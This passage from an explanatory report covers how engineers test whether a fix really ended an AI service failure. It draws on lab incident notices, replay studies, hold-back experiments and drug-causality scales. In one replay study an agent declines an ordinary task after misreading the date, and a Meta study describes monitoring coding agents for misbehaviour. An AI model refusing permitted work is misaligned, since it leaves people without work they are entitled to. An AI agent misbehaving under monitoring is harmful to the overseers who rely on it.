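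The wording can also be the same whether or not a fix works. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an incident on 16 June:

| Time (UTC) | What Anthropic wrote or later reported |
|---|---|
| 17:29 | Anthropic is investigating |
| 18:00 | "A fix has been implemented and we are monitoring the results." |
| 18:15 | Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 are still producing errors |
| 19:20 | The errors end, according to the final summary |
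| 19:22 | "A fix has been implemented and we are monitoring the results." |
| 19:32 | The incident is resolved |

Anthropic's final summary divides the incident into two phases, the first of which affected all Sonnet and Opus models and ended at 18:00. The first fix may therefore have ended that phase and left a second problem. But part of the failure may have faded on its own while the engineers were working. The second announcement came two minutes after the errors stopped, but staff probably applied the fix earlier and waited for a result before posting, so the order of the messages does not reliably show the order of events.

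Other notices report a recovery without crediting anything for it. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated errors on model gpt-5.5 in codex* (2026) went from "investigating" to "fully recovered" in about 50 minutes and named neither a cause nor a fix. Anthropic reported in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), from 22 September, that it had identified the cause and was working on a fix. Some models were back to normal 18 minutes later and the rest within an hour, but no update mentions the fix being applied. Customers learn less from such notices, but they aren't given an unsupported explanation.

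A prompt recovery is better evidence that a fix worked if staff announced the fix beforehand than if they credited it afterwards. On 27 November, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that staff had deployed a fix and were "monitoring for recovery", so they had committed themselves to an explanation before they knew the result. A prompt recovery after such an announcement could still be a coincidence.

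OpenAI sometimes publishes more detail. In one write-up, it explained that a new configuration had made an internal service repeatedly open connections, which used up capacity that other services needed. One of those services helps limit how many requests each customer can send. When it failed, Codex users received the error code for "too many requests", although they had not exceeded their limits. A user who got this error, waited an hour, and found Codex working again would naturally conclude that the limit had reset. Without the write-up, the user could not have found out that this was wrong.

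### Demonstrated, unresolved and well-supported cases

The cases differ a lot in how well the evidence supports the lab's explanation:

| Category | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrated false lesson** | Removal of Anthropic's December 2024 workaround | Engineers reproduced a second bug that the workaround had hidden |
| **Unresolved** | Corrupted answers from Opus 4 and 4.1 | They ended five days before the rollback |
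| | The compiler bug on Sonnet 4 | Engineers never reproduced it there |
| | Codex complaints in autumn 2025 | The team made many changes and reported no recovery |
| | Codex complaints in May 2026 | OpenAI did not identify the two issues it fixed |
| | OpenAI's undated notice | The system was normal before the fix was fully deployed |
| **Well supported** | Anthropic's routing fix | The mechanism was known and the misrouted requests could be counted |
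| | Anthropic's exact method for ranking tokens | It replaced a step that engineers had shown to be faulty |
| | Restored library settings in Codex | The same calculation ran 11 times faster |
| | Reversal of the musl change in Codex | Start-up failures ended when OpenAI undid one change |
| | Fix for Claude Code's forgetfulness | The faulty code accounts for the symptoms |

The withdrawn word limit in Claude Code falls between the last two categories. An ablation is the right kind of evidence, but the drop was small and Anthropic published few details. The default reasoning effort also falls between them, because the direction of its effect is fairly clear but the size isn't.

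None of these cases proves that a lab credited an unnecessary fix when the system had recovered on its own. The one demonstrated false lesson came from masking. The cases don't show that false credit is rare at AI labs, because none of the reviews includes a comparable failure that staff deliberately left alone. If a lab credited a useless restart, its review would probably describe a successful fix, or at most fall into the unresolved category.

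Labs also choose which failures to write about and how much to disclose. Willison (2025), a software developer who welcomed Anthropic's September review, quotes the company's remark that "we don't typically share this level of technical detail". A lab has more reason to publish when many customers are angry and its engineers have found a convincing cause. OpenAI's first Codex review is unusual because the team published it without having found a convincing cause. The complaints of May 2026 ended with a short message on social media, and smaller incidents get only a status notice. The published reviews therefore probably make labs look better at explaining their recoveries than they are, and the table can't be used to estimate how often labs explain them wrongly.

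## How to test whether a fix caused the recovery

To find out whether a fix ended a failure, engineers need to see what happens without it. Sometimes they can rerun the failure itself. Otherwise they can look for similar failures, users or machines that did not get the fix. Roughly from strongest to weakest, the main tests are:

| Test | What engineers compare | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
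| Replay | The same failure with and without the fix | The rerun recreates everything that matters |
| Reversal | The same system with the fix on, off and on again | The fault would not have returned at that moment anyway |
| Ablation | The system with each of several changes undone | The changes do not interact |
| Hold-back group | Randomly chosen users with and without the fix | Treating one group does not affect the other |
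| Difference in differences | Changes over time in a treated and an untreated group | Both groups would have changed equally without the fix |
| Interrupted time series | The trend before the fix and the results after it | The earlier trend would have continued |
| Recovery times | How long treated and untreated incidents last | The incidents were otherwise alike |

Replay is best for explaining one particular failure, while a hold-back group gives a better estimate of how much a fix helps on average.

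### Replay

In a replay, engineers restore the system to its state just before the fix, then run it forward several times with the fix and several times without it. The K2 Team came close to this by accident when it resumed a training run from the same checkpoint ten times.

A second attempt often succeeds without any fix, so a test of the fix also needs runs without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) made this comparison in a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, email customers and correct stock records. When an agent failed a task, another model read the record of the run and replaced one of the agent's actions. The researchers restored the exact state before that action by repeating every earlier step and checking that each result matched the original. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action,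 which served as a placebo. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates.

Across 62 failures, corrections from the best model, Grok 4.7, led to success in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo. But when the researchers replayed the original action from a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded without any correction, even though the researchers had excluded failures that often disappeared in an initial replay test. A team that made a useless change and reran the agent once could easily have credited the change with the recovery.

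In one task, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. It succeeded five times out of five with a corrected email, compared with once out of five with the original. If the correction had made no difference, the six successes would have been split this strongly in its favour only about once in 42 times. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead proposed changing the amount of a refund. The agent failed all five times with that change but succeeded three times with the original refund, so the proposed fix apparently did harm.

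Rerunning a task from the beginning is a weaker test, because the agent may never reach the situation in which it failed. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures of multi-agent AI systems on web tasks. A complete rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. The researchers raised this to 81% by replaying recorded model and tool responses up to the point of failure and running the agents live from there.

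They also compared several ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rerun with no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on their mistakes | 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun after criticism from another agent | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay with an intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay with a correction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |

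Reflection and criticism did no better than simply trying again. Without the first row for comparison, they would seem to repair a few failures. The targeted correction did much better, even with only one attempt.

Reruns can also make a good fix look useless. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 39 failed at least once. A rerun can succeed even when the fault remains. One system could not find the records it needed to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. On a rerun it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but its response stated that it had relied on general historical patterns.

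Replay fails when engineers can't restore something outside the system to its original state. In another of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia had answered the agents' original request but rejected the replayed one with a "too many requests" error. Models that companies run on shared servers can also respond differently to identical requests. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore measures how often a replay repeats the agent's original actions.

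Developers can make replay exact during training if they design for it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps it tested while fine-tuning (further training) existing models with 7 to 14 billion weights. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google checked for faulty hardware while training its Gemini 2.5 models by immediately replaying any step with suspicious measurements and comparing the results from each chip. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and only 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption. Engineers who replaced a chip after every suspicious step would have wrongly blamed the hardware about 94% of the time.

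### Replaying old failures to test standing rules

Replay can also test a rule that an organisation adopted long ago. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) did this with a personal collection of documents and scripts that AI agents edited every day. After each repeatable mistake, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a written rule or an automatic check, or corrected the affected document. For each of five past failures, the study used two copies of the collection, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

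The agent completed four of the five tasks, and only one failure recurred. When the agent added a new set of instructions without the automatic check, it forgot to update the totals in other documents in all three runs. With the check, it updated them in both completed runs. The other three failures did not recur, with or without their fixes.

This doesn't prove that those three fixes were needless. One blocks a destructive command that the agent never tried to use. Another blocks a punctuation mark, but a written ban on it remained in both copies. Only the third comparison tested a rule, and the agent checked for the latest decision on a question even without the rule that told it to.

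Three clean runs are also too few to rule out an occasional mistake. The original mistakes came from other models, so the rules may have been necessary then.

A replay can easily go wrong. In the fifth task, the agent read the current date from the computer's clock, concluded that the old deadlines in the documents were imminent, and declined the task because another rule told it to put deadlines first. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total, so a company could afford to correct the clock and repeat the test many more times.

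### Reversal

Engineers can also withdraw a fix to see whether the fault returns, and then restore it. Drug-safety researchers use the same reasoning to judge whether a drug caused harm. If a patient's rash clears up after they stop taking a drug, the drug may have caused it, but it may also have cleared up by itself. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, consider the evidence much stronger if the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. They also warn that stopping the drug reveals little if doctors treated the reaction in the meantime.

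Withdrawing a fix and seeing whether the failure returns gives stronger evidence that the fix worked than the recovery alone. This evidence is often missing because few people want the problem back. Similarly, a rash that clears up after a patient stops a medicine is weaker evidence that the medicine caused it than a rash that returns when the patient restarts the medicine. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* examined about 3,500 reports from Asia. The reaction eased after patients stopped the medicine in 52.1% of the reports, and returned after patients restarted it in 0.3%.

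*Correlation versus Causation?* covers 226 cases of liver problems in people who took the painkiller flupirtine. Only 15 cases have a recorded restart of the drug, mostly by patients acting without medical supervision. The problems returned or got worse in 13 of the 14 restarts with a known outcome. This is strong evidence against the drug, although people may be more likely to report a restart that goes badly.

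Reversal, or withdrawing the fix to see whether the fault returns, can mislead staff if the fault returns by coincidence. Suppose a fault has a 50% chance of appearing each day, whatever staff do. If they withdraw the fix for one day, there is an even chance that the fault will appear and make the fix look necessary. They can guard against this by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether the fix is on. If the fix does nothing, the chance that over six days the fault will appear on exactly the days when the fix is off is one in 64.

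A fix can also keep working after staff withdraw it. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression returned when doctors restarted a drug and raised the dose. But the drug's level in the body takes about a week to fall by half, so about a quarter remained after the two-week break. The report therefore describes the result as supporting evidence, not confirmation. If a new setting keeps a server's cache from filling up, the server may run well for hours after engineers remove the setting. They need to wait for the cache to fill again before they conclude that the setting was unnecessary.

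Some fixes, such as restarts, can't be undone the way a changed setting can. To test one, engineers have to leave the system alone the next time the fault occurs and see whether it recovers anyway.

### Ablation

Some patients in the flupirtine reports probably stopped all their painkillers at once, so we can't tell from their improvement which drug was responsible. Engineers have the same problem when they make several changes together. In an ablation, they undo one change at a time and leave the others in place, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's instructions.

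*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a coding agent whose success rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5% between two versions. The new version changed how the agent translates messages to and from the model's format, and removed one of the agent's modes. The researchers suggest that large changes to the connection with the model are risky. To find out which change lowered the success rate, someone would have to undo each one separately and rerun the tests.

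One-at-a-time tests give the wrong answer when changes interact. Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of requests, and staff make changes A and B. The failure rate drops to 2%, which could happen in two ways:

| Changes in place | Failure rate if either change is enough | Failure rate if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 2% | 20% |
| B only | 2% | 20% |
| Both | 2% | 2% |

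If either change alone is enough to produce the 18-point drop in the failure rate, removing only A or only B has no effect. An ablation that removes one change at a time would credit neither, and a team that then removed both would bring the failures back. If both changes are necessary, removing either one raises the failure rate by 18 points. Adding the two effects together would then credit the changes with a 36-point drop, twice the actual improvement.

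Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each added change, so ten changes have 1,024. The Shapley value divides the credit by averaging what each change contributes across every possible order of adding the changes. In both columns of the table, A and B each contribute 18 points in one order and nothing in the other, so each gets nine points.

Shah used this method to find which steps caused an agent to fail. In a simulated three-step run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the correct shares were about 0.455 for each of those steps and zero for the other. Shah's software estimated these shares as 0.44, 0.45 and about zero from a random sample of the possible orders.

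The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but engineers can't use it to decide which changes are safe to remove. Changes A and B get nine points each whether the chatbot needs just one of them or both, so engineers still need the full table.

### Hold-back groups

A hold-back group is a randomly chosen share of users or machines that doesn't yet receive a fix. Because the choice is random, any other differences between the two groups should be due to chance. If the fault is fading on its own, it should fade equally in both groups.

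Suppose engineers send 10,000 requests to servers with a fix and 10,000 to servers without it. Of these, 100 fail with the fix and 200 without, so the failure rates are 1% and 2%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the rates would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0017

The standard error is about 0.17 percentage points. The fix lowered the failure rate by one point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points. With 500 requests in each group, the standard error would be about 0.77 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

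Suppose the failure rate was 5% just before the engineers released the fix and 1% afterwards. In a before-and-after comparison, the fix would appear to have cut the rate by four points. But the rate also fell to 2% without the fix, so three of those points would have come anyway.

Meta used random groups to test a system that watches AI coding agents and sends them guidance when they go wrong. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model judged agents to have recovered in 90.93% of the 5,194 runs in which the system intervened once. The researchers acknowledge that some agents recovered before delayed guidance arrived, so this figure includes an unknown number of self-recoveries.

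For 15 days, Meta randomly assigned half of its traffic to the system and gave the other half no guidance. With the system, 5.07% of the agents' tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Developers also had to step in 4.2% less often. These figures cover all runs, including those that needed no guidance, so they can't be compared directly with the recovery rate. But they suggest a much smaller benefit than "90.93% recovered" might lead people to expect.

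In a separate random comparison, the system checked both groups for misbehaviour but sent guidance to only one. It found misbehaviour in 15.14% of checks in the group that received guidance and 18.61% in the other, a reduction of about a fifth. The result is less certain than the paper reports, because the significance test treated about 8,000 checks as independent although they came from only 1,470 runs. The paper does not report how many misbehaving agents recovered without guidance, which would have been more useful to know.

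Randomly assigned groups can still influence each other. Microsoft warns about this in its advice on experiments, because a change for one user may also affect the people they work with. Similarly, if an AI system's requests keep failing in the group without the fix and users resend them, the extra load can slow servers that both groups share. The group with the fix then does worse than it would if everyone had the fix, so the experiment underestimates the benefit.

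Microsoft also advises choosing carefully what to randomise. A website that assigns people to groups using cookies may put someone in a different group after they clear their cookies. For an AI agent, assigning whole sessions usually makes more sense than assigning individual requests, because a mistake in one step affects the next.

### Difference in differences

Sometimes a fix reaches only some users for reasons other than chance, such as where they live. Engineers can then compare how much each group changed, which is the method behind the earlier studies of football managers. Suppose a company applies a fix in one region but not in another:

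| | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Region with the fix** | 16% | 1% | 15 points |
| **Region without the fix** | 15% | 3% | 12 points |

In a before-and-after comparison, the fix appears to have reduced failures by 15 points. Difference in differences subtracts the 12-point drop that occurred without the fix, leaving an estimated effect of three points.

Comparing the change in failure rate in a region that received the fix with the change in one that didn't relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the fix, the average failure rate would have changed by the same amount in both regions. The regions need not start with the same failure rate. But if the company chose the region where failures had just reached an unusual peak, regression to the mean would make failures fall further there than in the other region even without the fix, and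 the comparison would wrongly credit the fix.

The answer also depends on whether we assume that, without the fix, the failure rate would have fallen by the same number of points in both regions or by the same percentage. In the region without the fix, it fell by 12 points, or 80%. A 12-point fall would have taken the other region from 16% to 4%, and an 80% fall would have taken it to 3.2%. Under the second assumption, the fix would deserve credit for only 2.2 points of the recovery, rather than 3.

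Valentelyte, Keegan and Sorensen (2022), in *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods*, show how much including an untreated group can change a result. In 2016, Ireland changed how it paid public hospitals for treating public patients, partly to encourage shorter stays. Payments for private patients in the same hospitals did not change. An analysis of public patients alone found that stays after hip replacements fell by 0.73 days, a statistically significant result. Difference in differences, with private patients as the untreated group, found a reduction of only 0.01 days, because their stays had been getting shorter too.

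Researchers can't test parallel trends directly, because they never see what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. Instead, they check whether the groups moved together beforehand, and they can also calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn their result. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) does this in a study of how Google's AI search summaries affected activity on Reddit. Its result for the number of people commenting each day remains significant if any unrelated divergence afterwards was at most half the largest divergence beforehand. For the number of comments, the limit is 30%. In the two-region example, an unrelated divergence of three points would explain the entire effect. If the regions often drifted apart by that much before the fix, the result would be very weak evidence that the fix caused the recovery.

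The method can also show that an AI tool changed something without improving the outcome that matters. Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI writing tool in different countries at different times. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada with those in Australia, using 279,131 petitions in all. The wording of petitions changed when the tool became available, but their outcomes did not improve.

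### Interrupted time series

If a fix reaches everyone at once, there is no untreated group. Engineers can still use the trend before the fix to predict what would have happened without it. This method is called interrupted time series, and a simple version uses the equation:

Y<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>X<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)X<sub>t</sub>

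Here Y<sub>t</sub> is the failure rate at time t, and t<sub>0</sub> is the time of the fix. X<sub>t</sub> is 0 before the fix and 1 afterwards. β<sub>0</sub> is the starting level and β<sub>1</sub> is the slope of the earlier trend. β<sub>2</sub> is the sudden change at the time of the fix, and β<sub>3</sub> is the change in slope.

Suppose a chatbot's failure rate falls by one point a day, from 20% to 11% over ten days. Staff then apply a useless fix, and the rate keeps falling from 10% to 1% over the next ten. The average rate is 15.5% before the fix and 5.5% after it, so the fix appears to have cut failures by ten points. In an interrupted time series, β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> are both zero, so the estimated effect of the fix is zero. *Environmental changes to reduce self-harm on an adolescent inpatient psychiatric ward* reports a real case of this kind. Self-harm had already been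 declining for two years before the hospital changed the ward, and the changes had no statistically significant effect beyond that trend.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend deciding in advance what kind of change to expect, such as a sudden drop or a gradual one. Researchers who choose after seeing the data may mistake a chance pattern for an effect. They also need to allow for other events at about the same time, similarity between neighbouring measurements, and seasonal patterns. For example, a chatbot may seem to recover every Saturday because fewer people use it at weekends.

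Interrupted time series analysis is especially risky for emergency fixes. Suppose the failure rate rises by chance from 10% to 12%, 14% and 16% over four days. Staff apply a useless fix, and the next day the rate returns to 10%. That is six points lower than the day before, but the earlier trend predicts 18%, so the analysis puts the fix's effect at eight points. Engineers would need a longer record that included earlier peaks to see that the rise was unlikely to continue.

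### Recovery times

A company with records of many incidents can compare how long they lasted with and without a fix. The main danger is that staff treat the worst incidents first. Suppose a fix shortens every incident by a quarter:

| | Incidents with the fix | Average length | Incidents without the fix | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 10 | 15 minutes | 50 | 20 minutes |
| **Severe** | 30 | 90 minutes | 10 | 120 minutes |
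| **All** | 40 | 71 minutes | 60 | 37 minutes |

The fix shortens both mild and severe incidents, but when the two are counted together, it appears to almost double their length. Comparing incidents of similar severity corrects this here, provided staff recorded the severity before they knew how long each incident would last. Nanda and colleagues' results may include a similar effect. Agents recovered in 79% of the runs with several interventions, compared with 91% of those with one, and the researchers attribute the difference to harder tasks.

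Timing can also bias a comparison of incidents with and without the fix. An incident that ends after five minutes usually gets no fix because nobody has had time to apply one, so the untreated group includes more of the shortest incidents, which can make the fix look less effective than it is. Measuring treated incidents from the moment of the fix can cause the opposite error, because an hour-long outage with a restart at minute 50 would count as a ten-minute recovery. A fairer method is to take all incidents still open at, say, minute 20, and compare how much longer they last if staff apply the fix then or leave them alone.

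*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) applies difference in differences to recovery times. It examined 95,522 security incidents at organisations that did or did not adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The researchers excluded incidents that overlapped with the adoption date, because the assistant was available for only part of them. They also excluded incidents longer than 12 hours, because factors such as shift changes can prolong those. The 12-hour limit could distort the result. If the assistant shortened an incident from 13 hours to 11, that incident would enter the data as a very long one and make the assistant look worse.

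### Failures that are hard to test

Some failures happen only once. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new failures from a more capable agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 attempts at their tasks, they found only three failures that occurred in at least two of three tries. When they replayed these without a fix, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none could be used to test a fix. As agents improve, more of their remaining failures may be of this kind.

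A hold-back group exposes users to a known fault. In the example with 20,000 requests, it caused about 100 extra failures. Holding back only 1,000 of those requests would cause about ten, but would raise the standard error from 0.17 points to about 0.45. Exposing users to the fault might be acceptable if it only slows answers, but not if it reveals private data or gives dangerous medical advice. In such cases, engineers should apply the fix everywhere and test it later on a copy of the system with invented requests. For less serious faults, they can release the fix to randomly chosen servers over several hours, so that every user soon gets it but engineers still have a comparison group.

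Replay can also have real-world consequences. If an agent has issued a refund, replaying that step could pay the customer twice. Shah's method does not cover tools with real side effects. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns programming and mathematics tasks to check whether a correction works, but for web browsing it asks a language model to predict the outcome. This avoids the side effects, but a prediction is much weaker evidence than a rerun.

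Finally, engineers may be unable to reproduce a fault. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 software tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The test code and logs were enough to assign a cause in only 36 cases (42%). Unstable networks and outside services were the most common cause, at 27% of all 86 tests. Some failures came from temporary conditions that did not appear in the test's code, such as a slow price feed or an unavailable website. If an engineer edited the code while the website was down, the test could pass once the site came back, and nothing in the code would show that the edit was irrelevant.

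## What a review should record when the cause is uncertain

Engineers on call have a strong objection to testing a fix carefully, because it can keep users waiting on a broken service for the sake of a more accurate report. A restart takes a few minutes, and an unnecessary one usually does little harm.

Restarting the server can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to work, but that doesn't justify recording that the restart worked. Suppose a chatbot failure costs the company $20 a minute, and a restart costs $200 in staff time and interrupted conversations. If a successful restart ends the failure an hour early, it saves $1,200. If staff give it only a 20% chance of working, the expected saving is $240, which is still more than the restart costs.

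Suppose also that the right cure always works within an hour, and that 70% of these failures end within an hour even without it. If the chatbot recovers in that time, the chance that the restart was the right cure rises only from 20% to about 26%. Restarting the server was still the right decision, but if the staff wrote that it ended the failure, they would probably be mistaken.

A restart can also do more harm than it seems to. When Huang and Liu did to five healthy servers roughly what a restart does, one of them collapsed. A restart may also erase a server's memory, which could have shown what was wrong. Engineers should save a copy of the memory first if that takes only seconds.

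### When a test is worth the delay

Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that the restart does nothing. For the next 40 failures, they toss a coin to decide whether to restart at once or wait ten minutes first. If the restart is useless, the waiting does no harm. If it works, each of the roughly 20 delays gives users ten more minutes of bad answers. The benefit of the test is that staff can drop a useless restart and save $200 in every later incident:

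| Situation | Expected cost of the delays | Expected saving | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures cost $20 a minute, with 100 more to come after the test | $2,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Failures cost $200 a minute, with 100 more to come | $20,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Failures cost $20 a minute, with 10 more to come | $2,000 | $1,000 | No |

These calculations assume that the test gives the right answer. With 40 failures, that is realistic only if a restart that works makes a large difference. The calculations also leave out the benefit of looking for the real fault sooner, which could easily be worth more than avoiding unnecessary restarts.

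In the second and third cases, staff should keep restarting the server and record that they don't know whether it helps.

### What to write down

Most ways of making a review more accurate take a few minutes of writing and no extra downtime. The company's review of the chatbot's failure might include these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Fix took effect** | 14:06, when the restarted server began to accept requests |
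| **First sign of recovery** | 14:20, when the share of bad answers began to fall |
| **Claim and confidence** | The restart ended the failure: 25% |
| **Rival explanations** | The failure ended by itself; traffic fell after lunch |
| **Prediction** | If the restart works, the next failure will end within 20 minutes of one |
| **Date to revisit** | After five more failures, or on 1 March at the latest |
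| **Similar untreated failures** | 14 of 20 ended within an hour |

The review should record when the recovery began and when the fix took effect, because a fix can't have started a recovery that was already under way. If the bad answers had begun to decline at 13:55, before the restart took effect, the restart could at most have sped up the recovery. Engineers should take both times from the system's records, since the time when someone typed a command or posted an update may be off by several minutes. They should also note how precise the records are, because a chart that averages over five minutes can't show which of two events two minutes apart came first.

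Official forms don't always distinguish between the date a company fixed the system and the date the harm stopped. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's form asks for an incident's end date without defining it. A company could enter either date. They also mention a useful practice, marking each date as known, estimated or unknown.

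A percentage shows how sure the reviewers are, and the company can check it later. If only half of the claims they rated at 80% hold up in later tests, they are overconfident. Listing self-recovery among the rival explanations also lets reviewers record it as a possibility, instead of crediting a repair, when nobody knows why the system recovered.

A prediction is useful only if the rival explanations imply different outcomes. "The chatbot will work tomorrow" is a poor prediction because the chatbot would probably work by then whether or not the restart had helped. The prediction in the table is better. If a third of untreated failures end within any 20 minutes, one quick recovery after a restart is weak evidence that the restart helped, but five in a row would happen by chance only about once in 240 times. A failure that continued for an hour after a restart would be strong evidence against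 the rule.

The review should record a date to revisit the claim, to keep a guess from becoming permanent. Until then, the on-call instructions can describe the restart as a provisional fix and link to the review, so that the next team knows how weak the evidence is.

The log of untreated failures can be used to estimate the base rate, the share that recover without help. Even a rough log is useful, but small numbers leave a lot of doubt. If 14 of 20 untreated failures ended by themselves within an hour, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If 80% of failures recover within an hour of a restart, then by the earlier formula the restart would have caused between none and about 43% of those recoveries.

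Staff also need to record why they left each failure alone and how long it had already lasted, so that they can compare it with similar failures that they treated. An automatic alarm log would also miss some failures. In the Microsoft study by Chen, Yan and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues, who add that other high-risk industries systematically track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

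### How much evidence supports these practices

The argument for recording separate times is mostly logical, but two cases also support it. Times and dates were enough to show that the tenfold increase in capacity in Google's model review and Anthropic's rollback for Opus 4 and 4.1 each came too late to explain the first improvement in its case.

Two studies indirectly support asking about untreated cases and other possible explanations. Martínez and colleagues tested a lesson for pupils, and Nakayashiki tested revised instructions for AI models. Neither study tested engineers writing incident reviews.

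Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays show that a company can sometimes recheck old rules using few resources, but they aren't evidence that setting a recheck date in a review makes anyone do it. Recording predictions and confidence ratings is a reasonable proposal borrowed from other fields. A company with many incidents could test the whole form by giving it to randomly chosen teams and comparing how often their claims and other teams' claims turn out to be correct.

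### Scales for grading a cause

Drug-safety researchers use standard scales to grade how likely it is that a drug caused a patient's symptoms. One is the WHO-UMC system, which the World Health Organization developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. It has six categories, which reviewers could adapt to a fix like this:

| Category | What it could mean for a fix |
|---|---|
| **Certain** | The timing fits, nothing else explains the recovery, and the fault returned when staff withdrew the fix |
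| **Probable** | The timing fits and other explanations are unlikely |
| **Possible** | The timing fits, but the system could also have recovered for another reason |
| **Unlikely** | The timing fits badly, and another explanation is plausible |
| **Conditional** | Staff need more data and are collecting it |
| **Unassessable** | The data are missing or contradictory, and staff can't get better ones |

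By these standards, most restarts that precede a recovery are only possible causes of it. The last two categories are especially useful because they let reviewers leave the question open and record whether further investigation could answer it.

The Naranjo scale uses points instead. Reviewers answer ten questions about a suspected drug reaction and use the total to classify the drug's role as doubtful (0 or below), possible (1 to 4), probable (5 to 8) or definite (9 or more). A reaction that began after the patient took the drug adds two points. Another plausible cause subtracts one, while ruling out other causes adds two. An improvement after the patient stops the drug adds one, and a return of the reaction when they take it again adds two.

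Applied to the chatbot, the scale would give the restart two points for coming before the recovery and subtract one because the failure could have ended by itself. The total of 1 makes the restart a possible cause. Even if staff could rule out every other explanation, the restart would score only 4 and still be a possible cause. If staff can switch a fix off and on, they could add three more points by showing that the fault returned without it and cleared up again with it, which would make the fix a probable cause. The points were not designed for software, so these totals show only how much evidence the scale requires beyond good timing.

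Trained people often disagree when they use such scales. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports a test in which seven investigators rated the same 40 suspected reactions on the Naranjo scale. Pairs of investigators chose the same class in 43% to 93% of cases. Their overall kappa was 0.45, which the study calls moderate. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.)

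The investigators called 3% of their assessments definite on the Naranjo scale, but 45% when they assessed the same cases with the new Liverpool tool. A label such as "probable" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale the reviewers used. The investigators' agreement was again moderate with the Liverpool tool, so two reviewers should grade each claim separately before they compare answers.

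A company could also test whether its scale works for reviewers who didn't help write it. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) ran such a test in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, because the Liverpool tool had shown high agreement when its developers used it. Four raters independently judged 48 drug-reaction pairs in a randomised comparison of the Liverpool tool with the WHO-UMC system. But this kind of test measures only whether reviewers agree, and they may agree because they all make the same mistake.

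When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an aircraft or other accident, it lists its findings separately from its statement of the probable cause, which it can reconsider if new evidence appears. In the chatbot's review, the memory warning, the restart and the time of recovery would be findings. The claim that the restart ended the failure would go in a separate section, where staff could later change it without rewriting the facts.

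### What the law asks for

Some companies must now also report serious AI incidents to governments. The main rules in the European Union and California ask for different things:

| | EU: high-risk AI systems | EU: the most capable general-purpose models | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First report** | Within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
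| **Cause** | A link, or likely link, between the system and the harm, then an investigation | A root cause analysis, under a voluntary code | Not among the main required contents |
| **Corrective action** | Required | Possible measures | Not among the main required contents |
| **Later changes** | A company can send an incomplete report first | Updates and a final report, under the code | A company can amend its report |
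| **Status in December 2026** | Unclear whether it binds anyone yet | In force | In force |

Most of the failures in this report would not count as serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, which limits the term to incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

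Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or policing, requires companies that have reported an incident to investigate it and take corrective action. It sets no deadline for completing an incomplete first report. It also forbids companies to alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless they tell the authorities first. This rule could apply to an experiment that switches a fix off and on. It seems not to cover an emergency repair, since it concerns investigations.

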